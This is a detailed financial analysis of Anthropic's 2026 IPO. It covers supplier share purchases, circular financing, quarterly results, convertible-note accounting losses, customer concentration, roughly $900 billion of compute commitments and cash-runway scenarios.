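On the day its public offering closed, Anthropic also sold 313,253,007 Class N shares to seven technology companies for $26.0 billion, in a private placement not registered with the SEC. The two sales together raised $119.5 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of that after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and Anthropic will spend much of the money on these. Critics therefore asked whether the suppliers were paying for their own sales.

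### Who bought, and on what terms

Each company had agreed to spend a fixed dollar amount at whatever price the public paid, so a higher price gave it fewer shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), calculated that $26 billion would have bought 351 million shares at $74, the middle of the original range. That is 38 million more than it bought at $83.

The amounts below come from the same analysis of the final prospectus. The last column shows what Anthropic has agreed to pay each company in the years ahead, where a figure is public. The Google figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors' earlier *Adding it Up* (2026).

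| Buyer | Paid for shares | What it makes or sells | Anthropic's commitment to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Cloud computing and its own AI chips, called TPUs | At least $121.3 billion |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | GPUs, the most widely used AI chips | No figure |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | GPUs that compete with Nvidia's | Up to two gigawatts of chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Computing equipment, which it leases to Anthropic | About $125.2 billion over five years |
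| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Cloud computing | At least $47.2 billion to June 2033 |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | Fast memory for AI chips | No figure |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Its parent, TSMC, manufactures chips that others design | No figure |

A gigawatt measures the electricity that the chips draw, and one gigawatt could power about 750,000 American homes. AMD's deliveries start in the first half of 2027, according to ARY News' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers*. Unlike the others, Micron and TSMC supply the whole chip industry. Only three companies make the kind of memory that Micron sells, so Anthropic depends on Micron even if it never buys from it directly. Micron had already invested in May, alongside the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix (Anthropic, 2026).

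Anthropic paid the banks no fee on the private sale, saving about $176 million at the main offering's rate. The buyers signed no lock-up agreement, but US rules generally make buyers of unregistered shares wait at least six months before selling them on an exchange. The non-voting Class N shares usually turn into ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

### How much of the money was new

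Anthropic received $26.0 billion in cash, but at least $12.5 billion of it came from companies that had already promised to invest.

Google had agreed earlier in 2026 to provide more financing if Anthropic met certain conditions, and $20 billion of this was still available before the sale. Google's $10 billion purchase counted towards it, so $10 billion remained. AMD had promised in July to buy up to $5 billion of shares in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase also counts towards that promise, dollar for dollar. For example, if Anthropic installs enough chips to require a $3 billion investment, AMD will owe only another $0.5 billion.

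The early payment was still useful to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could make its funding depend on revenue targets. Such funding is least reliable when sales disappoint, which is when a company is most likely to need it. Anthropic now has $12.5 billion that it can spend regardless of its sales or AMD's delivery dates.

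New commitments may account for much less than the remaining $13.5 billion. Nvidia disclosed in November 2025 that it had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors suspects its purchase fulfils that agreement. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion in the same month, according to Caproasia. If both purchases fulfil earlier promises, only the $2.5 billion from Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners was new. Neither link is certain, though, and Zinner counts only the purchases by Google and AMD as earlier commitments.

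### The larger stakes of Amazon and Google

The seven buyers' new shares make up 2.4% of Anthropic. Google's purchase raised its holding from 1.65 billion shares to 1.77 billion, or 13.4% of the company. Amazon took no part in the private sale but owns 14.6%. The underwriters then exercised their option to buy more shares, which reduced both stakes by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Part of Amazon's stake comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares on terms set in advance. Amazon's notes have a face value of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion Class N shares at about $3.37 a share. At the offer price, those shares were worth $152.8 billion.

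Amazon couldn't convert all the notes at once because its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12%. Converting all the notes immediately would have given Amazon 23.6% of the company. Amazon could have waived the cap but chose not to. When Anthropic went public, Amazon's older preferred stock and notes covering 293 million shares converted. The other notes, which cover 1.55 billion shares, became "rollover notes". These convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic must repay in cash any that are left when they fall due.

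Amazon's 14.6% stake seems to exceed the 12% cap, probably because the cap uses a wider count of shares, including some that Anthropic has not issued yet. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the two sales, and Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion.

At $83 a share, Amazon's shares and remaining notes were together worth about $289 billion, and Google's shares about $147 billion. Amazon had invested $13 billion, according to the economist Baker's *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026).

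### One dollar through the loop

In circular financing, a supplier gives its customer money that the customer uses to buy the supplier's products. The term became common in AI in the autumn of 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. By then, nearly every article about a possible AI bust mentioned such deals, according to *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). Nigel Green, who runs the financial advice company deVere Group, warned in October that Anthropic's IPO would pass the circular financing on to ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic's $2trn IPO puts AI's circular money machine on trial* (Gibson, 2026).

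If Google buys $1 of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends the dollar on computing in Google's data centres, Google records $1 of revenue. It doesn't record the dollar it invested as a cost, because it owns shares in return. If the computing cost Google 60 cents to provide, its accounts show a profit of 40 cents. But Google paid out a dollar, got it back and spent 60 cents providing the computing, so it has 60 cents less cash. In effect, it has exchanged computing that cost it 60 cents to provide for a $1 stake in Anthropic.

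The outcome depends on Anthropic's customers. If they pay well for what Claude does with the computing, Anthropic grows, other investors value it more highly, and Google's stake rises. Google can then report a second gain, on its investment, and has a good reason to invest again. If the customers don't come, the stake may become worthless. If it does, Google will have lost 60 cents on a deal it first recorded as a 40-cent profit.

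The money Nvidia invests can return to it less directly, because Anthropic may spend that money renting chips from a cloud company that buys them from Nvidia.

These investments have already produced very large gains. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At the end of September, Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion in its accounts, more than twice the roughly $110 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with it.

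Baker argues that Amazon and Google have helped Anthropic pay them, both by providing cash and by making investments that persuaded others to put money in. Baker sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising customer. The objection is that much of the money Anthropic spends with the two companies comes, directly or indirectly, from them, and that paying customers to buy your products isn't profitable.

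The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, worries more about hidden risk. Its November financial stability report describes chip makers that guarantee the resale value of the chips their customers borrow against, and that often buy shares in those customers. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), these companies could lose far more in a downturn than their balance-sheet debts suggest. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the AI commitments that large technology companies do not show as debt at about $3 trillion.

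Broadcom is the clearest example of a supplier with several financial ties to Anthropic. It leases equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it money for the rent, and now owns its shares. Campbell and Pau reported that Broadcom also provides a financial backstop for a $35 billion order of chips for Anthropic's use. If Anthropic got into serious trouble, Broadcom could lose a customer, a borrower and an investment at the same time.

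### How well the charge fits Anthropic

The suppliers' share purchases are small compared with what Anthropic has agreed to buy from them. Google's $10 billion is about 8% of Anthropic's commitment to Google, Microsoft's $1 billion is about 2%, and Broadcom's purchase is less than 1%. AMD's executives have said that a gigawatt of computing can cost tens of billions of dollars, so even AMD's full $5 billion would probably cover no more than a quarter of a two-gigawatt order. These figures leave out earlier investments and other promises. Amazon has invested $13 billion and had another $15 billion available under an earlier agreement. Together these would cover about a quarter of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon. That is a substantial part, as Baker says, but most of the money would still have to come from elsewhere.

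Most of the money for Anthropic's purchases has so far come from customers. The cash totals that Mowshowitz reported mean that Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, including money from suppliers. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was a positive $3.9 billion. This is the best evidence against the idea that Anthropic's purchases have depended on its suppliers' money.

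About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft fees to handle these sales, but a bank that buys Claude through Amazon is still an outside customer spending its own money.

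Anthropic's defenders can also point to its October filing, whose 33 exhibits include the financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Anyone can read the interest rates and ownership caps, but Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the price of the chips and the revenue targets behind Google's funding. Its suppliers' filings are often less helpful. Cape Fear Advisors compared them with Anthropic's and found 18 business ties, only four of which both companies named. Google's parent company, Alphabet, refers to Anthropic only as "a private company".

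The suppliers' shares have no general vote, so the suppliers can't use them to make Anthropic choose their chips. Their contracts may give them more influence. For example, the contracts set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

Owning shares may also encourage a supplier to deliver on time, which is valuable when chips are scarce. AMD's agreement has this effect, but AMD also invests more as Anthropic installs more of its chips. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to install them even if another company's would be slightly better. Anthropic says it can move work between different makers' chips according to price and performance. Being able to do so limits the problem, unless Anthropic is paying for chips it would rather not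 use.

Suppose a flour mill buys $100 of the bakery's shares, and the bakery spends the $100 on flour. If people buy the bread, the bakery can pay for the next delivery itself, and the mill has made a good investment. If the bread doesn't sell, the mill has to buy more shares to keep selling flour. The mill's sales look the same at first in both cases. Whether the loop is harmful depends on whether the bakery could pay for its flour if the mill stopped investing.

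Anthropic comes fairly close to passing this test for the coming year. About $70.7 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Revenue at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year would almost match that, although Anthropic must also pay its staff and other costs from it. The $26 billion from the seven buyers would cover more than a third of the year's commitments, but Anthropic could manage without it by using cash it already had. The later years are much harder to judge because most of the payments fall then, and Anthropic is counting on sales it has not yet made to cover them. The criticism would be much stronger if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and the suppliers responded by buying more shares or lending it more. It would also be stronger if Anthropic turned out to be paying its shareholders more for chips than it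 would pay other suppliers, but nobody outside the deals can check that while the prices are blacked out.

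## What the accounts show

In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $104 billion. Most of that loss was a noncash charge caused by the rise in Anthropic's own value. The company's running costs were $34.5 billion, more than half of them for computing, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Before interest, taxes, and gains or losses on its financing, the company came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

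| Quarter | Revenue | Growth | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | Loss | Negative |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 242% over two quarters | Loss of $1.7 billion | −13% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million | 19% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million | 15% |

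The exact revenue figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The results for January to March are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

None of the 2026 figures have been audited, including, as Rijo notes, the interim accounts in the prospectus. The audited accounts cover 2025 and earlier, when Anthropic was much smaller. Adjusted margins and customer counts are the company's own measures, which auditors don't normally check. Investors can sue over serious errors in a prospectus, audited or not, so Anthropic had good reason to be careful. But the first full audit of 2026 will come only with the annual report in 2027.

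### Why growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. The percentage would have fallen even if revenue had risen by the same dollar amount in both quarters, because the third quarter's growth is measured against a larger total. But the dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Anthropic attributed about $600 million of lost revenue to contractual discounts and price cuts that came with new model versions, Nolan reported. If customers had used Claude just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Lower prices therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown, and perhaps less than that, since some customers probably used Claude more because it was cheaper.

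Competition is a more likely cause. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and less from subscriptions. A company that pays by the token can often move work to another model within days, so a disappointing release can reduce revenue quickly.

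*Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) also mentions Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which beat Claude Opus 5.5 on several tests. Google released the model on 28 October, four weeks after the quarter ended, so it may affect later results but not these.

Some people blamed the season, since businesses may use less AI in the summer. But Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2025 was higher than in the previous six months combined, so any summer dip that year was too small to see.

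The first public prospectus, filed on 26 October, left out third-quarter results, and some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz disagreed, because 26 days from the end of the quarter is very little time to prepare accounts to the standard of a prospectus. Anthropic had also given investors early figures on 14 October.

Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the last quarter of the year. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, and that revenue may not grow at all. The first warning is hard to dispute, although companies put similar ones in every prospectus. Even at 47% a quarter, two more years of growth would take Anthropic's revenue to about $1.5 trillion a year, more than any company has ever had.

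### From a profit to a loss

Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the last seven quarters, the second quarter of 2026. In the next quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion but operating costs rose by $6.9 billion, to $17.5 billion. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity.

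Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Deutscher. In the third quarter it needed more than it had booked and had to rent the rest at short notice, which cost "significantly more".

The $5.0 billion that Deutscher calls a charge was rent for computers that Anthropic used, not a penalty or a one-off accounting entry. Anthropic would have paid a good part of it even under long-term contracts. If long-term capacity cost half as much, for example, Anthropic paid an extra $2.5 billion because it had planned for too little capacity.

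The donation charge did more than computing costs to turn the profit into a loss. Anthropic also publishes an operating result that excludes donations and the shares it gives to staff. These items cost about $1.2 billion in the second quarter and $3.0 billion in the third, based on the difference between the two results. All other costs, including computing, rose by about $5.1 billion, slightly less than revenue did. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after paying what MarketWatch's headline calls "the computing bill that erased its profit". Expensive computing is the main reason that profit before donations and staff shares hardly grew.

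Anthropic's spending on computing has fallen sharply relative to revenue from a year earlier. The company spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026). That is about 55 cents for each dollar of revenue, compared with $1.90 in the first half of 2025. In the third quarter, computing costs rose by 382% year over year, while revenue rose by 1,127%. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research quoted by MarketWatch, said that Anthropic had used its capital efficiently but that running more of its own computing would test this.

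### What the adjusted margin leaves out

Anthropic's operating margin, its operating result as a percentage of revenue, was −3% in the third quarter. Its adjusted operating margin, the figure it prefers, was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

The adjusted figure leaves out two costs, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) puts at the following amounts for the third quarter:

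- $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation, which is pay in the form of shares or rights to shares
- $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions

It does include the expensive short-term computing. Like any operating margin, it excludes interest, taxes and changes in the value of the company's notes.

Suppose a bakery sells bread for $1,000 and pays $850 in cash for flour, wages and rent. It also gives its staff shares worth $60 and a charity shares worth $120. Its adjusted profit is $150, or 15% of sales. Under standard accounting, it has lost $30, or 3% of sales. These are roughly Anthropic's proportions. The bakery has $150 more in cash, which helps in judging whether it can pay next month's rent. But its owners have covered the staff's work and the gift to the charity by giving up part of the bakery.

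Many technology companies leave out stock-based pay, which makes them look more profitable than they are. If Anthropic stopped giving its engineers shares, it would have to pay them more cash or lose many of them. There is a better case for leaving out the donations, because Anthropic doesn't need them to produce or sell Claude. Counting stock-based pay as a cost, but not the donations, would have made the third-quarter margin about 8%.

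The adjusted margin can also change substantially between early estimates and the final filing. In mid-October the third-quarter figure was 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg. By 2 November it was 15% on $17.0 billion, which made the adjusted profit about a third higher on nearly the same revenue.

### How a rising value produced a $104 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the first-half loss is among the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded, and explained that $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes like those Amazon holds. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook gave the same explanation, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's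 $80.7 billion loss* (2026).

Suppose a neighbour lends the bakery $100 when its shares are worth $1 each. The neighbour may later take 100 shares instead of getting the money back.

1. At first the 100 shares are worth $100, so the bakery's accounts show a debt of $100.
2. The bakery does well, and its shares rise to $10. The neighbour's right to 100 shares is now worth $1,000.
3. The bakery must raise the debt in its accounts to $1,000. It records the increase of $900 as a loss, although it has sold more bread than ever and paid the neighbour nothing.
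4. The neighbour takes the shares. The debt of $1,000 disappears, and the bakery never has to find the money.

The loss is real. The neighbour has received shares worth $1,000 for $100, and the other owners own less of the bakery than if it had borrowed from a bank. But they gave up that stake when they agreed to the loan, and the $900 loss does not measure whether the bakery makes money on its bread.

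Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. At the time of the IPO, Amazon's notes could convert into 1.84 billion shares. Each $1 rise in the value of a share therefore adds about $1.84 billion to Anthropic's recorded debt and the same amount to its loss. A rise of $39 a share would produce the whole $72.4 billion charge. Judging by the prices private investors paid, Anthropic's shares rose by a little over $30 between February and May alone, so Amazon's notes could account for most or all of the charge.

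The adjustment for financing agreements came to $94 billion over the full nine months, according to Associated Press. After that adjustment and the $1.26 billion operating loss, almost $9 billion of the net loss remains, which neither Associated Press nor MarketWatch breaks down. Most of this remainder arose in the first half of the year, and "just accounting" may not describe all of it.

Mowshowitz dismisses the note losses, arguing that the notes have in effect already become shares. That is a reasonable view of what Amazon will do, since the shares are worth far more than the cash it could ask for. But Amazon's rollover notes for 1.55 billion shares were still outstanding in the accounts after the IPO. If Anthropic keeps valuing them in the same way, a $10 rise in its share price will add about $15.5 billion to its reported loss. A $10 fall will produce a gain of the same size, so Anthropic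 could report a huge profit in a quarter when its business was doing badly.

For someone who bought shares at $83, the notes matter mainly because they increase the number of shares. The fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion already includes those shares, so subtracting the $104 billion loss as well would count the same cost twice.

### The $42 billion loss of 2025

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the company had "lost a whopping $42 billion last year" and that its expenses were still far higher than its revenue. A reader would naturally conclude that Anthropic had spent $42 billion more than it earned.

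Anthropic could hardly have paid out $42 billion more than it took in during a single year, because on Mowshowitz's totals it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money between its founding and October 2026. The first half of 2025 shows the same pattern as 2026, with a net loss of $13 billion but an operating loss of only $2.1 billion. The company's value nearly doubled between September 2025 and February 2026, which would have made the notes much more valuable. Most of the $42 billion was almost certainly the same kind of adjustment, and the operating loss was probably a few billion dollars.

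Anthropic's operating costs were almost three times its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 4% higher than revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Tangermann's description of the company as "nowhere near profitable" was therefore out of date.

### Cash flow

Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, the first period in which their cash flow was positive, according to Nolan. In the same period of 2025, they used $1.5 billion.

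Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year but still collected more cash than it spent. About $2.3 billion of its costs were shares for staff and non-cash donations, and without them it would have made $1.6 billion. A further $2.3 billion of cash probably came from interest on its savings and from timing, as some customers pay in advance and Anthropic pays some suppliers later. Cash from timing is less dependable, because a company that stops growing no longer gets more of it each quarter.

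Operating cash flow also leaves out what a company spends on buildings and equipment. This omission mattered less while Anthropic rented nearly all its computing, but the company plans to build its own data centres. Mowshowitz cites the positive cash flow as evidence that Anthropic is profitable, but it is weak evidence of a lasting profit, especially as Anthropic made an operating loss in the next quarter.

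### Who the customers are

Anthropic said that at the end of September 2026 it had more than 11,900 customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year, over 12 times as many as a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them had brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. In February, just over 500 customers had been spending at a rate of $1 million a year.

Anthropic still depends heavily on a few very large customers. Nolan reported that the top five accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Losing one of average size would cost Anthropic about 5% of its revenue, roughly the same as if each of its 250 customers above $10 million spent $7 million a year less.

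Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then. Companies define this measure in slightly different ways, but they usually divide what last year's customers spend now by what they spent then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new ones are excluded. If ten cafés each bought $100 of bread from a bakery last year, and eight of them now buy $150 while two have left, the bakery's retention is 120%, which would be a good result for many software companies.

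If the measure compares the third quarter with the same quarter of 2025, those customers brought in about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion. Customers who had joined within the past year brought in the other $4.5 billion or so. Anthropic's growth has therefore come mostly from existing customers using far more of Claude. That is a good sign for the product, but these companies can't increase their spending ninefold every year. Because the measure covers a full year, the very fast growth in the spring can hide a slowdown in the summer.

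Anthropic may not want to keep all of this revenue. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. On nine months of revenue, that would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than the operating loss for the period. If Anthropic catches these customers earlier, it will earn less from them.

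## The $900 billion of commitments and the plan to borrow

By the time Anthropic sold its shares, it had signed contracts to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) attributes the figure to the final prospectus, which updated the $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing. Press reports in October gave much lower totals. Anthropic had left the total blank in its first public filing, so journalists added up the parts they could find. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), for example, gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion.

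Most of the $900 billion in commitments isn't debt. If a bakery signs a ten-year lease on a shop at $100 a year, it has committed $1,000 but doesn't owe the landlord $1,000 today. The landlord still has to provide the shop, and the bakery can earn money in it, but the rent stays the same even if nobody buys the bread.

### Whom Anthropic has to pay

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Until |
|---|---|---|
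| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five years from the start of each lease |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Nscale, Lambda and other cloud companies | About $85 billion | Not known |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 |

The Broadcom figure comes from Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, and seems to combine the $125.2 billion of newer leases with an earlier one. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, which used the 2 November filing. The Microsoft minimum is slightly higher in the final prospectus. The Nscale and Lambda row is the total of the cloud contracts counted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the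 hook for billions in compute*, minus the four largest.

These rows leave more than $250 billion for everyone else, probably including many landlords and power suppliers. Anthropic doesn't name them all. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai only in Akamai's filings. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, but left this estimate out of its table of commitments.

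### How firmly the contracts bind

The contracts with Google and Amazon set a minimum, and if Anthropic uses less, it pays the difference. Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. The Microsoft contract is almost as strict, though Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

SpaceXAI's contracts are much easier to end. Either side can do so on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that run out in January and March 2027. Anthropic may therefore pay far less than $120.5 billion, but it could also lose the computing capacity at short notice.

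About $186.2 billion of the total depends on conditions or carries a right to cancel before the work starts. For instance, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). These terms would not help Anthropic much in a bad year, because many of the conditions depend on whether the supplier finds money, premises or permits, not on whether Anthropic still wants the capacity. In the filing of 2 November, only $4.3 billion of the conditional payments fell in the first twelve months.

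Debt market conditions may be a bigger problem for Anthropic if it is short of computing capacity. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk's SpaceX competes with those companies, so he had a reason to exaggerate. If he was even partly right, some of the capacity Anthropic is counting on will arrive late or not at all.

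### When the money is due

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The bills therefore rise by about two-thirds after the first year. The low average after 2030 leaves out the new contracts Anthropic will have to sign as its current chip leases end.

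Even the first year may cost more than $70.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' breakdown of the slightly lower figure in the 2 November filing leaves about $20 billion for SpaceXAI, roughly what Anthropic would pay if it gave notice as early as possible. Keeping the full capacity, at $3.1 billion a month, until the end of September would add about $15 billion.

The longest contracts are for power and buildings, and some last 20 years. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the contract prices rise every year, and Anthropic bears the fuel costs of some gas-fired plants without a cap. The Broadcom chip leases last only five years, so Anthropic will probably replace its chips several times while still paying for the power plant built for the first ones.

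### Why sign so early

A developer needs land, power and permits before anyone can install a chip, and usually has to borrow the money. A long lease with a well-known tenant helps persuade the bank to lend. By signing early, Anthropic gets buildings that might not otherwise exist.

It also avoids renting at the last minute. Anthropic says that it has underestimated its needs before, and that its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, it signed those deals after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its tool for office work. Leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet started using grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion in the first half of 2026.

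Anthropic doesn't publish what it pays per chip, but its third-quarter results give a rough idea of how much extra it paid to get computing quickly. Short-term contracts made up about half of its computing bill. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. At the second-quarter ratio, it would have paid $1.7 billion less. Much of the short-term computing probably came from SpaceX, whose largest customer paid it $5.0 billion that quarter. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Bloomberg had identified the customer as Anthropic.

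Signing early means Anthropic has to guess how much computing it will need and what that computing will be worth. If its sales disappoint, it will be paying for capacity it doesn't need, and if better chips make computing much cheaper, it will be paying more than a rival that waited.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is the company's programme for dedicated data centres. Partners such as Fluidstack, a data centre developer, find the land and power and run the buildings, although press reports often describe the data centres as Anthropic's own. Anthropic leases the space and, separately, the chips. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of that year, which shows that other companies pay for much of the construction.

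Separating the two leases lets Anthropic secure a building years ahead and choose the chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. Anthropic hopes to use the new data centres to replace its expensive short-term computing.

The programme should also make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three sell AI models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first, Forlini reported. They can also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders.

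In return, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would normally carry, such as rising fuel prices and half-empty buildings. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of one data centre operator's power contract. It has also promised to cover any increase its data centres cause in consumers' electricity prices.

### How long the cash would last

Anthropic reported $146.6 billion of liquidity as of the end of September, made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused bank credit. The share sales added about $117 billion after costs, bringing the total to about $264 billion. That is 3.7 times the first year's commitments but only 29% of the full $900.9 billion. Anthropic plans to use the proceeds of the share sales for "general corporate purposes", including computing, which leaves it free to spend them on almost anything.

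The rest has to come mainly from customers, who have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Kahn reported that many can stop paying with little or no notice, and customers' contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue at the end of June. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum level of spending over several years.

Two cases show how much depends on growth. Both start with the $249 billion Anthropic has, excluding its bank credit. Both assume that costs other than computing, excluding staff shares and donations, start at the third-quarter pace of $18.5 billion a year and rise in line with revenue. Both ignore interest, tax and new fundraising.

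| | Revenue keeps growing | Revenue stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Rises by $5.4 billion every quarter, as in the third quarter | Stays at $17.0 billion a quarter |
| Revenue, year to September 2027 | $121.8 billion | $67.8 billion |
| Computing commitments | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Other costs | $33.3 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Result for the year | **$17.8 billion surplus** | **$21.4 billion shortfall** |
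| Each year after that, to 2030 | A surplus | A shortfall of about $68 billion |
| Money left at the end of 2030 | More than at the start | About $7 billion |

If revenue keeps growing at this rate, Anthropic won't run short of money. It would need to buy more computing than it has booked, but revenue from customers would pay for it. Even if growth stopped at the end of 2027, revenue would still cover the average bill through 2030. But by the end of 2027, Anthropic would have to be selling about $44 billion a quarter, two and a half times as much as now.

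If revenue stalls, Anthropic can pay its bills for about four years, until the cash is nearly gone at the end of 2030. The cash could run out sooner if the payments are concentrated in 2028 and 2029. If revenue fell by half and other costs stayed the same, the cash would last until the second half of 2029.

Some of the conditional contracts would probably lapse, so the stall case is a little too gloomy about what Anthropic would owe. But it is too optimistic about fundraising, because lenders and shareholders would see the trouble coming years ahead, and Anthropic would find it hard to raise money well before it ran out. Cape Fear Advisors also worked out a milder slowdown, in which revenue levels off at about $21 billion a quarter and Anthropic is still using up its savings from 2028 on.

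### Borrowing from banks and suppliers

In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might need new financing sooner than expected. Until then, it had borrowed little in its own name apart from Amazon's convertible notes. Most of the larger financing arrangements either come from its suppliers or put the debt in a separate company.

| Source | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Banks led by Morgan Stanley | $15 billion | Five-year credit line, almost unused |
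| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Notes that pay for chip rent only |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches computing milestones |
| Google | Up to $10 billion | Can depend on revenue targets |
| First chip-leasing company | About $35 billion | Broadcom guarantees $29 billion |
| Second chip-leasing company | $63 billion | First chips due in 2027 |

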